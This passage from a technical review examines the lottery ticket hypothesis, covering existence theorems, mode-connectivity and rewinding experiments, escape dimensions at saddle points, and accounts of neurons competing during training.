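where L is the number of hidden layers, p measures how smooth the function is and c is a constant. Apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a better rate for this class of functions.

The required width is enormous. It must grow faster than

n^(8L·r^(L−1)·(d+1) + 10)

With one input, one hidden layer and p = 1, the exponent is 26, so the expression is already 10^52 for 100 observations. The proof relies on whole small networks matching by chance, much as the proof by Malach and colleagues relied on a single path matching one weight. The subset sum proofs instead combine several imperfect pieces.

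Kohler and colleagues also tried the method on simulated data with one input, using 2,000 neurons in each of four layers and r = 8. For this design the exponent in the theorem would be 32,778. With 100 observations at the higher noise level, the median squared error was 0.0086, compared with 0.0136 for an ordinary network with three hidden layers and 0.0076 for a smoothing spline, a standard method for fitting curves. The method can therefore work at practical sizes, but the theorem does not explain why. The simulated curve also has a jump, so it violates the theorem's smoothness condition.

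These proofs rely mainly on training the output layer. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, trains all the weights of a similar network, but notes that training only the output weights would give the same convergence rate. The function is therefore present at initialisation only in the sense that the output layer can combine random features to approximate it. The result does not show that gradient descent finds a particular mask and switches off everything else.

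Smoothness doesn't make parity easy either. For a function of 50 inputs with p = 1, the error falls like n^(−1/26), so halving it takes about 67 million times as much data. Smoothness helps much more when there are few inputs, or when the data lie close to a surface with few dimensions. Kohler and colleagues prove a faster rate for the second case.

### Signal and interference

Training can use a circuit only if the gradient carries enough information to favour it over the alternatives. Whether it does depends on the loss and the labels as well as the network. In one experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the k slopes. One part of the network scored each picture, and another part combined the scores.

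Training on the final label alone became much slower as k grew, until there was no visible progress. Training succeeded when the labels also included the slope of each line, even though it ran for only 2,500 steps instead of 20,000. The network could represent the answer in both cases, but the extra labels directly specified what each part had to learn.

The rest of the network must also not drown out the circuit's signal. In the existence theorems, the mask ensures this. In the light bulb network, it keeps one of each intermediate neuron's 51 incoming weights and deletes the other 50. In the intact network, the combined signal from those 50 random weights is typically about seven times as large as the one the circuit needs, so it largely determines when the neuron is active.

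The unwanted connections affect the gradient too. For a weight w and a squared-error loss, the gradient on one example is

(p(x) − y) × ∂p/∂w

Both factors are computed on the full network. The output p(x) includes contributions from all the neurons outside the circuit, and the slope ∂p/∂w includes paths that the mask would delete. A step that improves the whole network may therefore damage the circuit by changing a weight that already had the right value.

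Kohler and colleagues reduce this interference by starting with output weights of zero and few connections between hidden neurons, and Edelman and colleagues by setting most incoming weights to zero. Both make these choices without knowing the target, whereas the mask in an existence theorem depends on it. Ordinary dense initialisation uses neither method, so researchers need to test whether a good subnetwork helps there, using experiments where they know the target network exactly.

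## 2020 to 2026: experiments on whether a good subnetwork makes training succeed

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket conjecture is that large networks are easy to train because SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork inside them. But when researchers applied Frankle and Carbin's pruning procedure to large image classifiers, the subnetworks it found at initialisation trained no better than random ones. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues investigated why in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019).

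### Subnetworks that become trainable after a short delay

SGD shows a network the training images in a random order, often with random alterations, so two runs from the same initial weights can end differently. Frankle and colleagues tested how much this randomness matters at different points in training:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and finish training each with a different random order of images.
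3. Mix the two sets of final weights, taking α times the first plus 1 − α times the second, for 30 values of α between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the highest error among these mixtures with the average error of the two copies.

They call the network stable at step k if the difference is below two percentage points. Mixing the weights of two networks that solve a task in different ways usually gives a useless network, so a small difference suggests that both copies ended in the same region of low error and that training had already settled on this region by step k.

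The small digit classifier was stable from the start. For the larger networks, mixtures of two runs from the same initial weights did no better than guessing. ResNet-20, a classifier for CIFAR-10, became stable after 3% of its training, and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, became stable after 20%.

Frankle and colleagues then repeated the pruning procedure, but rewound the surviving weights to their values at step k instead of their initial values. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how far into training the rewinding point had to be for the subnetwork to become stable. The subnetwork began to match the full network at about the same rewinding point.

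| Network | Full network | Subnetwork, initial weights | Subnetwork, new random weights | Rewinding point needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | start |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 3.5% |

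For the four larger networks, using the original initial weights gave almost no benefit, but training the full network briefly first did help. The subnetworks became stable no later than the full networks, and usually earlier.

The result also depends on the learning rate. With a lower rate, the method found subnetworks of ResNet-20 that were trainable from initialisation, but the full network then reached only 88.8%, so the subnetworks had a lower accuracy to match. On VGG-16, raising the learning rate gradually at the start had the same effect and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

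The full networks trained well from initial weights at which the method found no winning ticket, so the tickets it finds can't explain that success. The larger networks may still contain trainable subnetworks at initialisation, because the search could have missed them.

Later work supported the link between stability and accuracy. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) adapted subnetworks of shallower networks to the 32-layer ResNet-32. Those from ResNet-20 were fairly stable, with accuracy falling by at most 8.7% along the line between the weights of two runs. Those from ResNet-14 were unstable, with a fall of up to 69.7%, and were less accurate after training. In 2022, Utku Evci and colleagues found that winning tickets converge to solutions similar to the one the original dense network reached. A winning ticket may therefore succeed partly because its mask came from that dense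 network's training run.

### Adding a neuron to a start that works alone

Martinelli and colleagues tested the conjecture more directly by taking a subnetwork that is certain to succeed alone and training it inside a larger network. Their target was a function of two inputs computed by four ReLU neurons. They trained 100 networks from random initial weights to match it, each with one hidden layer of four neurons. Seven reached an error of essentially zero. Training had no randomness from small batches, so each of these seven sets of initial weights succeeds every time it is trained alone.

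They then added a fifth neuron to each successful start, drew its weights at random 30 times, and trained all five neurons together after each draw. Only about 65% of the runs succeeded, so a good start doesn't guarantee success. It probably still improves the odds, since only 7% of the random four-neuron starts had succeeded.

The added neuron interferes because all the neurons are trained on the same error. Suppose the correct output for some input is 1 and the original four neurons together give 0.4. The output is too low, so gradient descent increases their contribution. If the fifth neuron adds 1.1, the total is 1.5, which is too high, so gradient descent reduces the contribution of the same four neurons.

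For the whole network to succeed, the weights outside the subnetwork must also end up harmless. Pruning experiments avoid this problem by deleting weights that ended near zero in a successful dense run. So Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis about subnetworks trained alone can be true even if their conjecture about the full network is false.

### Regrowing connections against the subnetwork

To test a larger network, Martinelli and colleagues took winning tickets from the six-layer convolutional network that Frankle and Carbin had trained on CIFAR-10. They restored a random half of the deleted connections and chose new weights for them that would mislead the ticket. Let g be the gradient for the ticket's weights when it trains alone, and g′ the gradient for the same weights with the restored connections present. They adjusted the restored weights over 5,000 steps to minimise

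cos(g, g′)

which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Ordinary training then began, with every restored weight free to change.

These networks ended up less accurate than the tickets alone at nearly every level of pruning. Restoring the connections improved accuracy only for the sparsest tickets. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that the extra capacity made up for the disruption in those cases.

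They describe the enlarged networks as slightly larger, but the restored weights outnumber the ticket's by about four to one. Ten rounds of pruning leave about 11% of the weights, and restoring half of the deleted ones brings the total to about 55%. The search could also make the restored weights larger in magnitude than usual, which might hurt training regardless of the gradient's direction. A comparison with random weights of the same magnitude would separate this effect from that of the gradient's direction.

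When the restored weights were ordinary random values, the networks did at least as well as the tickets alone. Martinelli and colleagues reply that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a winning ticket always suffices. They are right, but many people who use the lottery metaphor probably mean only that a ticket usually suffices in an ordinary random network. The CIFAR-10 test doesn't refute this weaker claim. The evidence against it comes from the four-neuron test, where ordinary random additions caused about a third of the runs to fail. That test used a tiny network and required an almost exact match, whereas a photograph classifier can be accurate even if its other weights still have some influence on its output.

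### Why the number of tickets does not predict success

The lottery image also implies a formula for how fast wider networks should improve. Let p₀ be the chance that a network with four hidden neurons fails. A network of width m contains C(m, 4) subnetworks with four hidden neurons. If any successful one were enough, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that the whole network fails would be at most

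p₀^C(m, 4)

If p₀ = 0.9, for example, a network of width 8 has 70 such subnetworks, so its chance of failing should be at most 0.9^70, or about 0.0006. Frankle and Carbin make their tickets by deleting individual connections, which gives far more subnetworks. With two inputs and one output, eight neurons have 24 connections, and there are about 2.7 million ways to keep 12 of them. The predicted chance of failure would then be about 1 in 10^124,000.

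Martinelli and colleagues measured the failure rate for a similar four-neuron target, using 4,000 random starts at each width from 4 to 7. The rate fell as width increased, but far more slowly than either count predicts.

One reason is that the subnetworks share neurons. In a network of width 5, any two of the five four-neuron subnetworks have three neurons in common. If one fails because its neurons all start on the wrong side of the data, the others probably have the same problem. In a network of width 8, each neuron belongs to 35 of the 70 subnetworks, and at most two subnetworks can be chosen without overlap. Even those two aren't independent, because their outputs are added together and they learn from the same error.

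Martinelli and colleagues also tried less extreme counts. In one, only separate groups of four neurons count as independent tickets, so the chance of failure is p₀^(m/4). In another, each neuron counts as an independent attempt to learn one of the four features the target needs. The chance that one neuron succeeds is then (1 − p₀)^(1/4), or 0.56 for p₀ = 0.9, and the network fails if fewer than four succeed. The table shows each formula's predictions for this illustrative p₀.

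| Width | Four-neuron subnetworks | Independent subnetworks | Independent neurons | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.025 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.0006 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

The observed failure rates lay between the predictions for independent neurons and for separate groups when those predictions used the measured p₀ instead of 0.9. A version of the lottery analogy might therefore fit the data if it has far fewer tickets than there are subnetworks. But neither formula is realistic. The formula for independent neurons, for example, ignores the possibility that two neurons learn the same feature. Four widths on one small task are also too few to determine the shape of the curve, and the work is a preprint from May 2026.

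### How extra neurons open a way out

Martinelli and colleagues explain the benefit of width differently. Gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum, a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Adding a neuron can turn such a minimum into a saddle point, which is flat at the centre like a mountain pass but has directions that lead down. Martinelli and colleagues call these escape dimensions.

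The idea goes back to a result that Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari proved in 2000. Suppose a network is at a local minimum and one of its neurons has incoming weights w and output weight u. This neuron can be split into two copies that both keep the incoming weights w but have output weights γu and (1 − γ)u. For example, an output weight of 2 could become 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. The function stays the same because the two copies add up to the original neuron. All the slopes of the loss also remain zero, because the slopes for the copies' incoming weights are γ and 1 − γ times the original slopes.

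But the copies can now move apart. Change the incoming weights of one by (1 − γ)δ and those of the other by −γδ, where δ is a small list of numbers. To a first approximation, their effects on the output cancel. If the activation function σ is smooth and the loss is half the squared error, the loss changes by about

½ γ(1 − γ) × E[e(x) u σ″(⟨w, x⟩) ⟨δ, x⟩²]

Here e(x) is the network's output minus the correct output, σ″ is the curvature of the activation function, and E is the average over the data. The factor γ(1 − γ) is positive when γ is between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. So unless the average is zero for every δ, at least one way of splitting the neuron allows the loss to fall. Other ways may still leave a trap, and a nearly flat saddle can slow training for a long time. Henning Petzka and Cristian Sminchisescu extended the result to deeper networks in 2021.

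Martinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a three-neuron network trained to imitate a four-neuron target. When the network got stuck at a squared error of about 0.0001, they restarted from the same initial weights, with one neuron split into two almost identical copies. Training slowed near the old minimum, then the copies separated and all four neurons converged to the target's weights. However, three neurons couldn't reproduce this target from any starting weights, so the fourth also added capacity the network needed. A second example avoids this problem by expanding a four-neuron network to five neurons. The larger network escaped the old minimum but then got stuck at another with lower loss.

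The explanation also relies on counting. In 2021, Berfin Simsek and colleagues worked out how many sets of exact solutions a network has, and how many sets of saddle points it inherits from narrower networks by duplicating neurons. For a target with four neurons, their formulas give 24 sets of solutions and 51 sets of saddles at width 4, but 287,784 sets of solutions and only 6,051 sets of saddles at width 8. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers do not give the chance of reaching a solution, which also depends on how large a region of initial weights leads to each one. Counts of subnetworks do not give that chance either, for the same reason.

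Researchers have found similar structures in other models. Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), shows that the weights learned by small dense associative memories, which are networks that store patterns, are saddle points of larger ones. He uses this to speed up training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) describes training as movement from one saddle to the next, and uses this to explain why networks often learn simple solutions before complex ones.

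Escape dimensions may explain why training succeeds, but they don't show which neurons the trained network will rely on. In another model, Thériault finds that when a network has more hidden units than it needs, only some of them end up matching the target's hidden units. This looks more like the selection that Frankle and Carbin had in mind.

### A race between neurons

Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studies how this selection happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Early in training, the data give each neuron a target direction for its incoming weights, roughly the difference between the sums of the examples in the two classes, counting only the examples that activate the neuron. Let θ be the angle between the neuron's incoming weights and this direction. Once its output weights point the right way, its incoming weights grow at the rate

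λ × |w_out| × G × cos θ

where λ is the learning rate, |w_out| the length of the list of output weights and G the strength of the signal from the data. A neuron at an angle of 30 degrees initially grows about five times as fast as one at 80 degrees, if they are otherwise alike. Both also turn towards their target, so the slower neuron's rate picks up later. By then it is behind, and because the incoming and output weights speed up each other's growth, the lead can widen exponentially.

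Once the leading neurons reduce the error, the signal weakens for every other neuron that responds to the same examples, so the slower neurons' weights stay small and those neurons can be deleted after training. In an experiment on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Pinson found that neurons' initial angles largely predicted which ones would end up with large weights.

The analysis assumes that initial weights are small and that each neuron keeps responding to the same examples over the period it covers. Pinson argues that groups of neurons approximately meet the second condition before the loss drops. Martinelli and colleagues consider these conditions very specific. Even when the conditions hold, the neurons are not independent tickets, because the winners hold back the others.

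A similar competition occurs in networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Such networks can represent numbers as waves, and a neuron may start with a mixture of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that the initial values determine which frequency dominates, because a frequency that starts larger and better aligned grows faster.

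### Features that start near their final place

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, use a task in which they can see what each neuron has learned. The network evaluates logical formulas such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". A neuron can detect that the first clause is true by giving positive weights to A, B, C and D. Neurons that count against a "true" answer give one of a clause's inputs a positive weight and the other three negative weights. Bebchuk and Shavit call these sign patterns codes, and one neuron can hold codes for several clauses.

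They compared the signs before and after training for every pairing of neuron and clause, and counted a pairing as near if at most one of its four signs was wrong. The next table gives the share of near pairings at initialisation for networks with 32 hidden neurons. Both masks keep half the first-layer weights.

| Network | All pairings | Pairings that became codes |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 39% | 59% |
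| Random mask | 37% | 55% |
| Mask from a trained copy, initial weights | 37% | 69% |

The mask from a trained copy placed near pairings where the final codes would appear, without creating more of them overall. Part of this advantage must come from information the mask carries from the earlier training run. The full network has no mask, so its figures are better evidence about ordinary training. They suggest that the initial weights influence where features form but leave much undetermined, since about four in ten of the final codes started with at least two wrong signs.

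Crowding explains some of the remaining cases. Promising pairings failed more often in training when the neuron was already close to codes for many other clauses. In one run, a neuron would have had to hold four codes after retraining, but the fourth moved to a different neuron. Whether a location succeeds therefore depends partly on nearby codes, just as a subnetwork's success depends on the rest of the network.

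Bebchuk and Shavit define a ticket as a set of promising locations, which several masks may make usable, and warn against describing it as a finished circuit in the initial weights. Subnetworks chosen using a trained copy reached 76.7% accuracy after retraining from the initial weights, compared with 73.6% for random masks and 77.1% for the full network. Most of the experiments used 16 or 32 hidden neurons, and Bebchuk and Shavit compare their findings to a now common cancer therapy when it had cured only laboratory mice.

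In all this work, training selects a neuron, a frequency or a location for a feature, much as in the parity experiments of Edelman and colleagues. None of it shows training selecting the kind of arbitrary masked circuit that the existence theorems guarantee. A hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 entrants in Pinson's race but 2^1000 neuron masks. Doubling the width doubles the number of entrants but squares the number of masks, so the modest benefit of width that Martinelli and colleagues measured fits a race between neurons much better than a lottery among all subnetworks.
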